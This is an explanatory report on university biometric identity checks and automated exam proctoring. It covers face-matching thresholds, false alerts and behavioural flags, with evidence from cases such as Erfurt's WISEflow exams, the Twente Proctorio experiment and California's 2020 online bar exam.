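# Biometric identity checks and exam proctoring at universities: errors, bias and harms to international students

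## What are biometric identity checks and automated proctoring, and where do students meet them?

Biometric identity checks recognise a person by physical or behavioural traits, usually the face and sometimes the voice or typing rhythm. Automated proctoring software monitors a student's camera, microphone or screen during an exam and flags events for review. Universities use identity checks to confirm that the person enrolling, attending or entering a building is the student on record. They use proctoring to look for cheating in exams taken outside an exam hall. Many remote exams use both because, with no examiner in the room, someone else could take the exam or the right student could get help.

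International students (those enrolled in a country where they are not citizens or permanent residents) tend to face more of these checks than their classmates. Many take an English test before any university admits them, and those living abroad on a student visa may have attendance requirements tied to the visa.

### Detection, verification and identification

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, processed so that they can identify the person or confirm their identity. For example, software can convert the photograph on a student card into a string of numbers that describes the face and can be compared with other faces. Those numbers are biometric data, whereas a photograph that a porter only looks at is not. Students cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password, and some universities' rules reflect this. Purdue University's internal standard, *Biometric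 Technologies (S-14)*, calls such data "unique and immutable" and requires the chief information security officer to approve any use of them for identification or authentication.

Face detection, the simplest operation, checks whether a face is in the picture without identifying whose it is. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around a face to focus. In an exam, face detection can register an empty chair or a second person in the room.

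Verification, which engineers also call one-to-one matching, compares a person with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity. In 2017 Beijing Normal University had two face readers at the entrance to a women's dormitory. Hudson (2017), in *Chinese university using facial recognition for physical access*, described residents swiping a student card, keying in an ID number or saying their name. In each case, the person claims to be a particular resident, so the software needs to compare their face with only that resident's stored picture, called the reference image.

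Identification software searches many stored records to find out who a person is, without the person first claiming an identity. Engineers call this one-to-many matching. South China Morning Post's *Chinese university says new classroom facial recognition system will improve attendance* covers a 2019 pilot in two classrooms, where a camera took attendance by capturing students' faces "without their cooperation". The students had not given their names, so the software had to find a name for each face.

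Verification and identification both produce a similarity score. If the score is below the match threshold, the software reports that the two pictures may not show the same person.

### From application to graduation

A student in Lagos who applies for a master's degree abroad will probably first have her identity checked by a testing company, when she takes an English test. At a test centre, staff inspect her passport and photograph her. If she takes the test at home, she shows the passport to her webcam. If a university admits her, she proves her identity again at enrolment, either in person or by uploading a picture of her passport and a new photograph of herself, which staff or matching software may compare. The university can then use the photograph it keeps as the reference image for every later check.

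Once teaching begins, students have to show that they attend, and most of the common tools for this are not biometric. A lecturer may put a changing QR code on the screen for students to scan, an app may record the phone's location, or a reader at the door may register a tap of the student card. All of these collect information about where a student goes, but they detect the phone or card rather than the person, so a friend who carries the phone can check in an absent classmate. Face-based attendance prevents this by checking the student's face. South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence is watching China's students* describes a student in Xi'an who had to pass face scanners both to register attendance and to enter her dormitory, while cameras above the blackboards monitored whether the class was paying attention.

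Universities also use browser locks during exams, and people often mistake these for biometric tools. A browser lock prevents a student from opening other windows, copying text or switching programs until she submits her answers. It does not measure the student, but universities often run it alongside a webcam system that does.

Finally, students may meet biometric checks at the doors of campus buildings, though universities can avoid biometrics here too. Kawooya (2026), in *Stanford Unlock allows mobile pass to access dorms*, reported that Stanford extended one alternative in October 2026 by launching a phone pass that opens student residences. At the University of Virginia, George Mason University and Rockhurst University, students can choose between a card, a phone and biometric authentication to enter residences, dining halls and libraries, according to Spaces4Learning's *Three U.S. Universities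 Install Acre Security Access Control Platform* (2025). The system covers more than 69,000 students, but that figure comes from a company news release and counts everyone with access, so it doesn't show how many chose the biometric option.

Few students will meet all of these checks at one university, but the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing has combined several. *Major Events*, the university's own account of its digital projects, describes a facial recognition system that opens doors, checks identity and handles sign-in for students, staff and visitors. The university added real-time monitoring of students' temperature and "behavior trajectory" as an epidemic measure.

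### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

A remote exam usually starts with an identity check. The student holds an identity document up to the webcam and looks into it. A person or matching software then compares the student's face with the document. Some services also require a room scan, in which the student turns the camera around to show the desk and surroundings.

After that, the process depends on which service the university has bought. In live proctoring, a person watches students by webcam during the exam, often several at once, and can interrupt. In recorded proctoring, the service stores the video, the sound and the contents of the screen, and a person reviews all or part of the recording later. In automated proctoring, software analyses this material and raises a flag when it registers, for example, a missing face, a second voice or a long look away from the screen. A flag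 marks an event for human review and is not a finding of cheating.

Commercial services mix these arrangements. Software may alert a live proctor to one student among a dozen, or flag the parts of a recording that a lecturer should review. "AI proctoring" on a university's website can therefore mean very different levels of human involvement, and a student who wants to know who will see her bedroom has to ask which arrangement applies.

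Proctoring also varies in how much it relies on biometrics. A live proctor who compares a face with a passport by eye is doing the same manual check that invigilators have always done. Face detection software checks only whether a face is in view. Verification software compares the face at the keyboard with a reference image, either at the start of the exam or repeatedly during it. The same distinction applies to sound, since detecting speech through a microphone does not establish whose voice it is.

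Before the Covid-19 pandemic, remote proctoring was used mainly for distance-learning courses and professional certificates. In March 2020, universities in many countries closed their campuses a few weeks before final exams. Some replaced exams with coursework or open-book papers. Others bought remote proctoring, often at short notice, for students who had enrolled in on-campus courses and had never agreed to sit exams on camera at home. Testing companies faced the same problem and moved admissions and English tests into candidates' homes. When campuses reopened, some universities went back to exam halls, while others kept the software, particularly for online degrees.

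There is no reliable recent count of the universities that use automated proctoring. Vendors advertise numbers of clients and exams, but a client may be a whole university that requires proctoring or one department that uses it twice a year. A licence may also cover only a browser lock, or a webcam system that lecturers need not use. Growth since 2020 is easier to establish from particular deployments than from any total. The two that drew most attention in autumn 2026 were used outside exams, one at the door of a student residence and the other in the lecture hall.

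### Face-operated doors at the University of Kentucky

The University of Kentucky is testing facial recognition entry at Woodland Glen IV, a residence hall on its campus in Lexington. On its information page, the university told residents to expect an enrolment email in January from the supplier, Alcatraz AI, and described participation as "completely voluntary". Residents can still open the building with their student card or its phone version, including when the system fails to recognise them, and they still need the card at the front desk and for their own rooms. The university promises to use the biometric data only to verify access, and not to track where students go or how long they stay. It says it started with this hall because of the building's layout and entry patterns.

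The trial had grown by the autumn. The fullest account is SmarterArticles' *Voluntary Until It Is Not* (2026), a blog essay that relies on Lexington newspapers and television stations, so its details are second-hand. It describes a two-week trial of scanners in September at a second residence complex, Kirwan-Blanding, and plans for scanners in parts of the medical campus, biomedical research buildings and athletics practice spaces. A trade press article, Burt's *Alcatraz expands biometric access control feature set, customer base* (2026), supports the general account by listing the university among Alcatraz's new deployments. The Alcatraz device, called Rock, replaces iris scanners that the university had described as "non-functional", so biometric entry was not new to the campus.

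Joe Monroe, the university's police chief, told a local station that the system assigns points to the geometry of a face and turns them into a number, and that "there's no pictures stored". That is a fair lay description of biometric data as defined above. The system is still biometric without stored photographs, because the software matches the number.

The rules differ by door. SmarterArticles, citing the Lexington Herald-Leader, reports that people who enter the most sensitive places, such as the police department and research facilities, must enrol their faces, while enrolment is optional in residence halls. The police evidence room requires both a credential and a face. This is verification in the terms used here, because the credential supplies a name and the face confirms it. When a residence door opens to a face alone, the software has no name to check, so it has to search the records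 of everyone enrolled for that door. Strictly speaking, this is identification, even though the university's page describes it as verifying identity. The software searches only a small group of volunteers, so this use is very different from a camera that searches for strangers in a crowd.

The University of California, Los Angeles, considered adding face recognition to its security operations in 2019 but dropped the idea early in 2020 after sustained student protests (Campus Security Today, *UCLA Abandons Plans To Use Facial Recognition On Campus*, 2020). The University of Kentucky's campus police have a policy for using face recognition, according to *University of Kentucky Police*, an entry in Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology. The policy is not evidence of any particular use, and the entry does not connect it with the residence doors.

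In a February 2026 guide for universities, Alcatraz suggests face entry for libraries during late-night study and also mentions exam proctoring, according to SmarterArticles. There is no public sign that Kentucky plans either.

### Cameras in Nanjing's lecture halls

In the autumn of 2026, students at Nanjing University learned from a notice that the university would start using a "smart classroom system", according to *“南京大学智慧教室统计课堂抬头率、出勤率”引争议，校方发布情况说明* (2026), a report on the Chongqing news site 华龙网. The notice and a screenshot that spread online at about the same time started an argument. The screenshot showed a lecture hall from several cameras, with a row of statistics underneath. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) gives these as 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 per cent and a "heads-up" rate (the share of students with their heads raised)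 of 92.63 per cent.

According to public bidding documents, the contract was worth 31 million yuan. The university reportedly installed the equipment in 113 classrooms and lecture halls on its Xianlin campus over the summer. China Digital Times reports that the system can detect faces, track posture and movement, register whether the lecturer is standing, sitting or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussion. Its stated purpose is to assess teaching quality and student engagement. Chinese commentators objected that the university had not asked staff or students for consent, and one of them, the blogger Ye Kefei, wrote that students would start acting attentive for the camera.

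The university responded on 4 November. According to *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, it said the system no longer counts raised heads and denied the rumour that attendance would affect course grades. It also said that, without authorisation, the system does not collect faces or other biometric information when used for teaching, and does not perform face recognition. *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (2026), in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, adds the university's explanation that somebody captured the screenshot in May, during online supervision of teaching at the Suzhou campus. If so, the picture predates the summer installation at Xianlin and is weak evidence of what the cameras there do.

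The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because every figure in the screenshot could come from counting. Ninety-five people out of an expected 159 is 59.75 per cent, and 88 raised heads out of 95 is 92.63 per cent. The software could calculate both without identifying anyone. A system can detect faces all day, as the bidding documents suggest, without recognising whose they are. However, the university's phrase "no longer" implies that it once counted raised heads, and "without authorisation" allows for authorised face recognition, without specifying who could authorise it.

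Caixin found that several other Chinese universities had already brought in systems like Nanjing's. These systems record attendance, whether students' heads are raised, and how full the front rows are.

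## How does the software decide that a face does not match or that a student looks suspicious?

A face matching alert depends on the similarity score and the match threshold, while flags for suspicious behaviour depend on events the software detects during the exam. A student's lawsuit over face matching in exams at the University of Erfurt in Germany made the system's settings public.

### Face matching at the University of Erfurt

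The University of Erfurt held its first online exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic, according to its *Software-supported monitoring for electronic remote exams* (2024). Students who took them at home used WISEflow, an exam platform from the Danish company UNIwise. Each student first took a webcam picture of their face as a reference image. During exams, the webcam took more pictures at irregular intervals, and Amazon's face matching service, Rekognition, compared each one with the reference. If the similarity score was below 99 per cent, WISEflow alerted the examiner, who had to give the student a chance to explain and could then open a cheating investigation.

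Erfurt has since stopped holding remote exams with photo monitoring. A rule in force from 1 April 2026 bans them, according to the university's privacy notice for the WISEflow platform, *Datenschutzerklärung über die Nutzung von WISEflow an der Universität Erfurt* (2025).

Rekognition compares faces in four steps, according to *Rekognition face matching*, a technical summary from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The software first finds the face in the picture. It then crops the picture to the head and turns it upright. Next, it converts the cropped picture into a list of numbers called a face vector. Finally, it compares this vector with the one from the reference image and returns a similarity score from 0 (very low) to 100 (very high).

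The score is affected by the light, the angle of the head, the camera's focus and resolution, facial expression, make-up, and anything that covers part of the face, such as glasses, hair or a hand, although ideally it would depend only on whose face it is. The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two pictures match, by setting a threshold, asking a person to look, or both.

The reference image determines what a match can prove. WISEflow uses the first picture a student takes on the platform, according to the supplier's help page, *Invigilation Features*. A match therefore shows that the same person has sat every exam, but not that this person is the one who enrolled. If the first picture was of a stand-in, the real student would fail the later checks. At the University of Erfurt, the only other proof of identity in a written remote exam was the student's university login. The university's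 guidance for staff, *Anleitung zur Durchführung von rechtssicheren und datenschutzkonformen elektronischen Prüfungen* (2023), did not allow them to ask students to hold an identity card up to the camera, because the university wanted to collect as little data as possible.

Another exam platform compares live pictures with both the first picture of the session and the student's profile picture, according to YouTestMe's *How to Ensure Secure Online Tests with Facial Recognition*. The first comparison can reveal that somebody took over partway through, and the second can also reveal that the wrong person was there from the start.

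WISEflow does not show students the pictures it captures during an exam or the pictures' scores. The examiner sees the latest score, the average, the lowest and the number of pictures, and can set a flag on any of the three scores. One bad picture can affect all three scores. For example, if a student has 39 pictures that score 99.9 and one that scores 60 because she was looking down at her keyboard, her lowest score is 60 and her average is 98.9, both below a threshold of 99.

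Erfurt's guidance lists several innocent reasons for a low score, including a poor reference image, a head turned away from the screen, light from behind and technical faults. It still calls these cases "begründete Verdachtsfälle" (justified suspicions), an odd term for cases that may have an innocent cause. However, staff may not treat an alert alone as evidence of cheating under the guidance. They must review each case individually and hear the student's side.

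### What a score of 99 means

A similarity score of 99 per cent does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the student is genuine. Amazon's explanation makes this easy to misunderstand. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the score as a measure of "how likely" two faces are to be the same person, then warns that even 99 per cent does not guarantee a match.

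Developers design their own scales for the score, so raw scores from different programs cannot be compared directly. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested four commercial face matching programs. They worked out which score on each program's scale produced a given rate of false matches, and compared the programs at those scores.

To turn a score into the probability that a student is an impostor, a university would need to know how often genuine students get that score with ordinary webcams, how often impostors get it, and how many impostors there are. The number of impostors matters a lot because, if almost nobody sends a stand-in, a low score is more likely to come from a genuine student in bad light than from an impostor.

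### Choosing the threshold

The software can fail to recognise the genuine student (a false non-match) or accept somebody else (a false match). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a student scores 99.8 at her desk in the morning and 97.5 in the evening with a lamp behind her. Her sister, sitting the exam for her, would score 98. With the threshold at 99, the software catches the sister but also raises an alert about the student in the evening. With the threshold at 97, it accepts both of them. With the threshold between 97.5 and 98, it makes both errors, accepting the sister and rejecting the student in the evening. No threshold gets all three pictures right, so only better pictures or better software would help.

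Amazon gives 80 as an example of a threshold for sorting photographs and film and 95 as an example of a high threshold for checking identity. It recommends 99 where accurate matches are especially important. Erfurt's setting therefore guards against false matches, but a high threshold also produces more false non-matches, which put innocent students under suspicion in an exam. Amazon's best-known defence of 99 concerned policing, where a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with police mug shots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used a threshold of 99 per cent instead of the default, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

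How often this happens depends on the software and on the pictures. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Examplify, the exam software used by 99 of the top 180 US law schools, and found that it checked faces with face-api.js, a free program with publicly available models. They tested this program and four others on several collections of photographs. The table gives their results for three of the programs on two of the collections.

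| Program | Government photographs: false non-matches | Government photographs: false matches | Photographs from the web: false non-matches | Photographs from the web: false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| face-api.js (in Examplify) | 0.66% | 21% | 14% | 0.42% |
| ArcFace | 12% | 2.2% | 23% | 1.2% |
| VGG-Face | 4.1% | 78% | 3.4% | 42% |

VGG-Face rejected few genuine people, but on the government photographs it accepted the wrong person more than three-quarters of the time. ArcFace accepted far fewer impostors but rejected more genuine people. The results for face-api.js are the most worrying for a university. It wrongly rejected fewer than 1 in 100 genuine people on one set of pictures and about 1 in 7 on the other, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure to a university whose students are rejected at the second rate.

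These results are several years old and come from free software. The best commercial programs are now far more accurate. On pictures like those that governments use, they can reject fewer than 1 in 100 genuine people while accepting fewer than 1 in a million wrong ones, as Edakoth and colleagues note. In a test by the laboratory iBeta at a threshold of 95, Rekognition failed to match only about 1 in 3,500 genuine pairs of pictures in the demographic group with the worst result. However, iBeta used sharp, well-lit pictures with nothing covering the face, and AWS gives no such figure for a threshold of 99. AWS advises customers to test the service on their own pictures, since a well-lit selfie and a blurry picture from a doorway camera will probably produce different error rates.

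*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires biometric logins to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but recommends only that they reject the right person less than 5 per cent of the time. NIST tolerates more wrong rejections because someone wrongly rejected can usually try again or log in another way, and it requires a non-biometric alternative. This works well for a login, where the user knows that the attempt has failed, but a student in WISEflow didn't know when the software had taken a picture, so she could not move the lamp and try again.

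### Sixty checks in one exam

Even if the error rate for a single comparison is small, the chance of a false alert grows over an exam because the software may make dozens of comparisons. YouTestMe's software checks faces every 60 seconds, or 60 times in a one-hour exam. If each check is independent and has a probability *p* of a false non-match, the chance that a genuine student gets at least one alert in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

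The following example uses invented numbers to show how false alerts add up over repeated checks. If the software checks each of 200 genuine students 60 times during an exam, a false non-match rate of 0.1 per cent means that about 12 students (6 per cent) get at least one alert. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, about 52 students (26 per cent) do. At 5 per cent, the limit that NIST recommends for logins, about 95 per cent of the students would get at least one alert.

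In practice, repeated checks on the same student are not independent. A lamp behind a student's head will probably still be there a minute later, and a bad reference image affects every comparison in every exam until somebody replaces it. Burgess and colleagues found that errors rose sharply when the lighting differed from that in the reference image, and they point out that an exam can start in daylight and end after dark. Turning the head also caused errors. At 60 degrees, most of the programs they tested failed to recognise the majority of people, although Examplify's program did better. Facial expression made little difference.

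Some causes of failed matches persist from one exam to the next. NIST (2019) tested software that searches large collections of faces and attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor pictures. Ageing probably matters less during a degree, since Burgess and colleagues found that newer reference images helped very little.

Some people are also harder to recognise than others, whatever the lighting. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes how some users of a biometric system have trouble getting in, while others are easy to impersonate. Researchers call the hard-to-recognise users "goats". *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports that, in iris recognition at least, which users are goats varies from one system to another. If the same is true of faces, a student could have constant trouble with one university's software and none with another's. Whether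 students with darker skin are more often hard to recognise is a separate but important question.

Who gets the alerts depends on whether the errors are clustered among a few students. Suppose that, in the same invented exam with 200 students, 10 are hard to recognise and have a false non-match rate of 8 per cent, while the other 190 have a rate of 0.1 per cent. The average is still about 0.5 per cent, and the software still produces about 60 alerts. But only about 21 students get an alert, compared with 52 before, and the 10 who are hard to recognise get about 48 of the alerts.

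A bad reference image can trigger several false alerts about the same student, which makes the error harder to spot. An examiner might ignore one alert but take five as strong evidence that somebody else is sitting the exam, even though five alerts caused by the same image are no better evidence than one.

### What a human reviewer can correct

An examiner can often resolve a false non-match by comparing the two pictures, for example when one shows a woman in daylight and the other in front of a bright window. WISEflow also lets examiners look at pictures from a student's earlier exams, which helps if the student's appearance has changed.

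People are less reliable at correcting false matches. Edakoth and colleagues asked 801 volunteers without training in face comparison to look at 12 pairs of faces each and rate how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial program had wrongly matched at one of three levels of strictness. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but fewer at the stricter settings, where the impostors who get through are the ones who look most like the person they are impersonating. The volunteers' success also depended on which program had made the errors.

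A strict threshold and a human reviewer are therefore not two independent safeguards. The reviewer may also never see an impostor who scores above the threshold, because reviewers usually look at a student in response to an alert, and such a score does not trigger one. Erfurt's guidance allowed staff to check pictures at random as well, which gave them some chance of noticing an impostor. The experiment did not test how well people recognise a genuine student whom the software has rejected, so it can't show how many false non-matches an examiner would correct.

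### When the software finds no face

The software has to find a face before it can compare it. A failure at this stage is not evidence about who the student is, but it can stop her from taking the exam. *Student Unable to Get Through Respondus Environment Check*, a post by lfleming on a forum for users of the teaching platform Canvas, describes a student who had tried three devices and often lost access in the middle of a test. She was using software from the US company Respondus, which has to detect a face before it lets a student start. Each time, she got a message that her face was not in view, although it clearly was. One forum post can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a student can be kept from sitting a test without being accused of anything.

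If the exam goes ahead, a failure to detect the student's face can look like bad behaviour. Respondus Monitor, an automated proctoring product, flags a student as "missing" when it can't find her for a period of time. Respondus acknowledges in *Understanding Proctoring Results* that this can happen while her face is plainly visible in the recording. Baseball caps, hands on the face, reflective glasses, dim rooms and backlighting make detection less reliable. In an earlier version of the page, Respondus explained that the software can't tell whether the test taker is "missing" or "different" if it doesn't detect a face.

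The three kinds of failure cause different problems for the student. If the software can't detect her face, she may lose time or access. If it detects her face but can't match it, she has to prove who she is. If it flags her behaviour, she has to explain what she was doing, perhaps weeks later and with only a few seconds of video to go on. An examiner who sees "missing" on a list needs to find out which of these happened, because the software may have failed to detect a student who never left her chair.

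### Behavioural flags

Automated flags are common in proctoring products. Heinrich (2025), in *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, studied the public descriptions of 33 products. Of the 24 described in enough detail to analyse, 21 had some form of automated flag. Some products analyse where a student is looking, others listen for speech, and at least one tracks lip and eye movements. Two suppliers, Honorlock and Proctorio, emphasise that they use face detection but not face matching. Heinrich could not test the products and found that suppliers disclosed little about how their AI works.

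Respondus Monitor flags, among other things, a missing student, more than one face and a possible change of person. It also flags problems that have little to do with conduct, such as a lost internet connection, a disconnected webcam or repeated warnings about bad lighting. Turning these warnings off triggers another flag. The software weights the flags and combines them into a "Review Priority" of low, medium or high, which helps the lecturer decide whose recording to watch first.

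This ranking depends partly on the lecturer's settings. The strict setting also flags students when their eyes or part of their face are out of the picture. The relaxed setting mostly checks that somebody is there, and Respondus recommends it for exams in which students may use notes or write on paper. According to Respondus's description of the feature, lecturers can change the setting after the exam, and the priorities and rankings then change immediately. The same recording can therefore make a student look more or less suspicious depending on the setting.

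Flags are most useful for directing a reviewer to a moment in the recording, and some are more informative than others. A flag for a second face may lead to video of somebody reading out answers. It may also lead to a poster or a reflection in the student's glasses, according to *Understanding automated proctoring annotations*, a help page for another proctoring product. The reviewer can usually tell which by looking. The same page lists looking down to write as a common reason the software loses sight of a face. In that case the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the student was cheating, because a webcam above the screen can show that she is looking down but not whether she is looking at permitted scrap paper or a phone.

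Gaze flags have the same weakness. The software can at best estimate which way a student is looking. It can't determine why, and people look away from a screen to think as well as to read hidden notes.

A reviewer can learn more from sound, because it can reveal what was said. WISEflow's optional voice detection records sound during the exam, transcribes any speech and lets the examiner set a flag for each registered sentence. A student who reads a question aloud to herself could trigger the same flag as one who reads it to a friend on the phone. To distinguish the two, the examiner would have to listen for a reply, and even a second voice might belong to a flatmate in the next room.

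Respondus leaves it to the lecturer to decide what a flag means. But Heinrich identified three products, HirePro, IRIS Invigilation and Proctorstone, whose descriptions suggested that the software could make some decisions by itself, such as refusing a student entry, interrupting her exam or ending it early. HirePro advertised that customers could "eliminate manual reviews".

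## Does automated proctoring catch cheating, and how often does it flag the innocent?

Universities monitor remote exams because some students cheat, which also harms the students who don't. If half a class looks up the answers and the lecturer grades on a curve, the honest half gets worse grades for the same work. Julie Allegro Maples, an investor in the proctoring company Rosalyn.ai, argues in Wharton Magazine that honest students are disadvantaged when an exam has no proctor or a lax one. The rest of her article harshly criticizes automated flags, so she is not just promoting her investment.

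A student can also pay someone else to sit the exam. Lecturers can make cheating harder by shuffling the questions or cutting the time allowed, but these measures do not fully deter students from working together or hiring a stand-in, according to *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024). To stop stand-ins, someone has to check the identity of the person taking the exam.

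Monitoring also makes some remote exams possible. A parent without childcare, or an applicant who lives a day's journey from the nearest test centre, may only be able to sit an exam at home, and few universities would accept the result of an important exam that nobody supervised. In *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, Dalrymple (2026) argues that several layers of security can give candidates more choice and better access without weakening trust in the results. He works for PSI, which sells such exams, but many test-takers also seem to like them. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 people who had taken remotely proctored exams. Just over half preferred online exams to traditional ones, and 77 per cent thought the trade-off between privacy and exam integrity was sensible, compared with 41 per cent in a similar survey in 2020. Only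 about a fifth of the new respondents were students, but their views on privacy did not differ from the others'.

Cheating in online exams is common, but its exact rate is unknown. In a review of surveys, 29.9 per cent of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 per cent during it (cited in Topaz and Bahl, 2026, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*). The true figures may be higher, since some students won't admit to cheating.

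Topaz and Bahl studied a course at Brown University in the United States. In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave his students a closed-book midterm to take at home, and the 59 who later completed the course averaged 95.7 out of 100. The same students averaged 48.8 on the final exam, which they took in person under supervision. Another 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. Others blamed nerves or a harder final for the drop in scores. If they were right, the students who did best on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final, and Topaz and Bahl calculated that the correlation between the two scores should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06.

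Cheating would explain this, but so would a final that tested quite different knowledge. Nobody can tell from the scores which students cheated, if any did. The case is still a good argument for supervising exams, but it isn't evidence for proctoring software, because the supervised final was held in person.

### The University of Twente experiment

To measure how much cheating the software detects, researchers need to know who cheated, which they rarely do in a real exam. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues therefore paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to take a mock test at home, on a first-year course the students had already taken. They asked six students to cheat by whatever technical means they could devise, and five to act nervously but answer honestly. The other 19 behaved as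 they would in a real exam.

The experiment tested Proctorio, an automated proctoring product that combines camera, microphone and keyboard data into a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and treats 60 or more as high by default. On the default settings, no recording reached 60, and Bergmans and colleagues counted none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students as flagged. Six staff members who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, using the software's output as a guide. They caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student.

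The researchers then gave the software an unfair advantage by using their knowledge of who had cheated. They adjusted the settings for each of the six cheaters in turn, to see whether any combination would place that student among the most suspicious fifth of the group. They found no such combination for three of the six.

Six cheats are too few to establish a detection rate. Software that catches 40 per cent of cheats would miss all six about one time in 20. The lack of flags among honest students is even weaker evidence, because software that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them would flag nobody in a group of 24 about 29 per cent of the time. The students also had nothing at stake, knew more about computers than most and could compare ideas. According to Motherboard, a Proctorio spokesperson pointed to the study's shortcomings and to three other studies with larger and more varied samples.

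Ordinary students would not necessarily be easier to catch. Bergmans and colleagues asked for technical methods because an earlier, informal test had shown that Proctorio could hardly detect traditional ones such as cheat sheets. The experiment did not test whether Proctorio can detect impersonation, because none of the six sent a stand-in. But the reviewers reported that the ID scan was sometimes too unclear for them to recognise the student.

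Burgess and colleagues, whose face matching tests appear above, examined the security of four products used in US law exams and also found that people could easily defeat all the anti-cheating measures.

The largest recent test comes from Caveon, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) reports on undercover candidates who sat more than 100 professional exams in the United States, some remotely and some in test centres, and broke the rules according to a script. Human proctors missed more than 90 per cent of the attempts, and when they noticed something, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue. In the remote exams, 60 per cent of the undercover candidates finished with another person in the room.

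Caveon sells an alternative to conventional proctoring. It also trained its candidates to break rules, so real cheats would probably get caught more often. Its most useful finding is that test centres did little better than remote proctoring. At the centres, 97 per cent of candidates got notes or other banned material past check-in, and nobody stopped those who then used printed notes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

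Even software that works much better than Proctorio did at Twente can flag more innocent students than cheats. Suppose that 1,000 students sit an exam and 20 of them cheat. The software flags half of the cheats and 5 per cent of everyone else. That makes 10 correct flags and 49 wrong ones (5 per cent of 980), so about one flag in six is correct, and the other 10 cheats are not flagged.

Most flagged students are honest, as are most students with low face matching scores, because honest students greatly outnumber cheats. If *b* is the share of students who cheat, *s* the share of cheats whom the software flags and *f* the share of honest students whom it flags, then the share of flagged students who cheat is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table uses the same invented software and varies only the number of cheats.

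| Cheats among 1,000 students | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 500 | 250 | 25 | 91% |

A flag is therefore much stronger evidence in an exam where half the class is cheating than in one where almost nobody is. The cheating rate in any single exam is probably lower than the surveys' figure of more than half, because that figure counts students who admitted cheating in an online exam at some point. A lecturer who receives a list of flags doesn't know which row of the table applies to her class.

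### Flags in the California bar exam

In October 2020 California used ExamSoft's software to hold its first online bar exam, the test law graduates must pass to practise in the state. The state bar reported flags against 3,190 people. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* says 8,920 people completed the exam, while Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) says 9,301 did. On either count, more than a third of the candidates were flagged, some for looking away from the screen and others for having food or a phone with them.

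The state bar sent 432 of the people flagged a notice of a possible violation. By 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47 of these notices, and six were still pending. The upheld cases were about 1.5 per cent of the people flagged.

These figures only roughly measure how often the flags were right. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), the 47 cases included leaving the camera's view and having an electronic device in the room, but also having food or drink there, which few people would call cheating. But staff upheld a notice only on "clear and convincing evidence", so they may have cleared some people who cheated. Nobody knows how many cheats the software failed to flag. Still, at least 2,758 people had a flag that the state bar did not think worth a notice.

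A state bar official called the number of flags "not alarming" for an exam of that size, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*. That view is reasonable if staff use flags only to decide which recordings to watch first. But 385 people who received notices had no violation upheld by early January. For them, the flag had become an accusation that could delay their careers. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, said the state bar had sent the notices without anyone watching the recordings. The state bar said staff had reviewed the recordings first.

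ExamSoft had told the US Senate that trained people review the recordings before the client gets a report, and that a second reviewer settles discrepancies. The digital rights group EFF asked why, in that case, so many flags had reached the state bar.

California sent a notice to about 1 in 21 remote candidates. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150, or about 1 in 400, and Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to its 1,116. These differences probably arose because each state set its own rules of conduct and decided which flags to pursue, rather than because Californians were that much less honest.

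### What human review can repair

Human review is a limited safeguard because universities often leave flagged sessions unreviewed. ProctorU, a large US proctoring company, announced in May 2021 that it would stop selling services in which software alone monitored the exam and the university had to review the flags (ProctorU, 2021). Its own data showed that universities and other clients reviewed only about 11 per cent of flagged sessions. An audit at the University of Iowa found that 14 per cent were reviewed there.

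This is understandable, because reviewing recordings is slow and tedious. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students can take nine hours, and many flags are for things like a barking dog or a student rubbing her eyes. The reviewers at Twente found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the highlights.

If staff reviewed 11 per cent of the 59 flags in the hypothetical exam, they would look at six or seven and find about one of the 20 cheats. Innocent students whose flags were not reviewed would be safe unless a lecturer acted on the software's ranking alone.

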